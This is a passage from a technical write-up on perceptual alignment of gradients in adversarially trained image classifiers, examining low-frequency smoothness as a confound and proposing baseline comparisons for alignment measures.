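Smoothness is the most serious confound, because it can favour all three accounts at once. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so a blurred gradient will tend to look more like a photograph, lie closer to an estimated manifold and have a larger inner product with the image. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a frequency spectrum like that of natural images, while attacks on a standard network were spread evenly across frequencies. They suggested that this bias towards low frequencies might be why robust gradients look meaningful. They cite a precedent in feature visualization, where researchers generate pictures of what a network responds to and sometimes restrict the search to low frequencies to make the pictures recognisable.

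Other papers also report that robust networks rely more on low frequencies. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute adversarially trained networks' robustness to this reliance. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes an experiment that altered photographs while preserving the features a network extracted from them. The altered images differed from the originals mostly in low frequencies when the features came from a robust network, and mostly in middle frequencies when they came from a standard one.

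Results on the attacks themselves are less consistent. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial images differ from clean ones mainly in low frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues found relatively more high-frequency content in attacks on a standard network. A likely explanation, from Krishnamachari and colleagues, is that an attack follows the gradient and so has a similar spectrum, and the gradient's spectrum varies with the dataset, architecture and training method.

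Their measurements also show that a smooth gradient does not require robust training. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but to low frequencies on SVHN. SVHN is also the dataset on which Shah and colleagues found that standard networks' gradients ranked pixels better than chance, although they used a different architecture. Training on images with altered textures, which encourages networks to use shape, also moved sensitivity towards lower frequencies.

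This complicates comparisons between training methods. In the same study, adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset, while noise training shifted the spectrum only slightly. The noise was probably the weaker treatment, since clean CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.5% with noise training and 81.6% with adversarial training. Comparing perceptual alignment at those settings would mix the effect of the training method with a large difference in smoothness.

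Krishnamachari and colleagues also trained networks for smoothness directly. Their low-frequency penalty is proportional to the share of the loss gradient's squared length above a chosen frequency, so scaling the gradient down does not reduce it. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 87.1% accurate. When they cut each test image into four squares and shuffled the squares, its accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 45.2% for the adversarially trained network and 66.5% for the standard one. By this test, it relied on the large-scale arrangement of the image about as much as the adversarially trained network did.

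Such a network would be a useful control. If its gradients were as perceptually aligned as an adversarially trained network's but its margins were smaller, smoothness would explain the alignment better than margin. Because the penalty uses their channel-averaged measure, the researcher should also check the spectrum of each colour channel separately.

### Baselines

A similarity score means little without the score that an uninformative gradient would get. For two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Natural images give a much higher baseline because they vary mainly in a few directions. For two unrelated vectors drawn from a distribution with mean zero and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_j$,

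$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big] \approx \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}$$

The mean squared cosine similarity is one divided by the number of dimensions that the distribution fills, as Salvatore and colleagues measure it. They found that natural images of one class fill about 10 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine similarity of about 0.32, positive or negative. For random directions, that value would be more than 17 standard deviations from zero. Signed similarities average out over many pairs, but absolute values such as image alignment do not.

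Three baselines would therefore be useful for every measure of alignment:

| Baseline | What it shares with the robust gradient | What equal scores would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length only | The measure detects no alignment |
| Robust gradient from a different image | Smoothness, and any tendency to be large near the centre | The alignment is not specific to the image |
| Standard gradient with the robust network's spectrum | Smoothness and the image it comes from | Robust training improved the score only by changing the balance of frequencies |

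The comparison gradient should come once from another image of the same class and once from an image of a different class. If only the same-class gradient aligns with the image as well as the image's own gradient does, the network may be using something like a fixed template for the class. This baseline would also test Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet result by showing whether median alignment still grows with median margin when each gradient is paired with the wrong image.

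The last baseline would start with the Fourier transform of a standard network's gradient, which gives the strength and position of each wave. The researcher would keep the positions but replace the strengths with the robust network's average over many images, producing a map about as smooth as a robust gradient. The average is preferable because the strengths of the robust gradient at the same image could carry over information about that image's edges. The standard network and its margin do not change, so if the filtered gradient looked as object-like as the robust one, a large margin would not be necessary for that appearance.

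In the Gaussian example, a similar filter reproduces the robust gradient exactly. Multiplying each entry of the standard gradient by $s_i/(s_i + t)$, where $s_i$ is the variance of the clean data in that coordinate, turns $(1, 10, 100)$ into $(0.91, 0.91, 0.10)$ at $t = 0.1$, which is the noise-trained solution. The filtered and robust gradients would therefore get equal scores on any measure of direction, even though all three accounts hold in this example. Equal scores on photographs would not refute the accounts either, but the measurement would then give no evidence for anything beyond smoothing. If the robust gradient scores clearly higher than the filtered one, it must differ in where its patterns lie or in how their strengths vary from image to image, because a fixed filter cannot change either.
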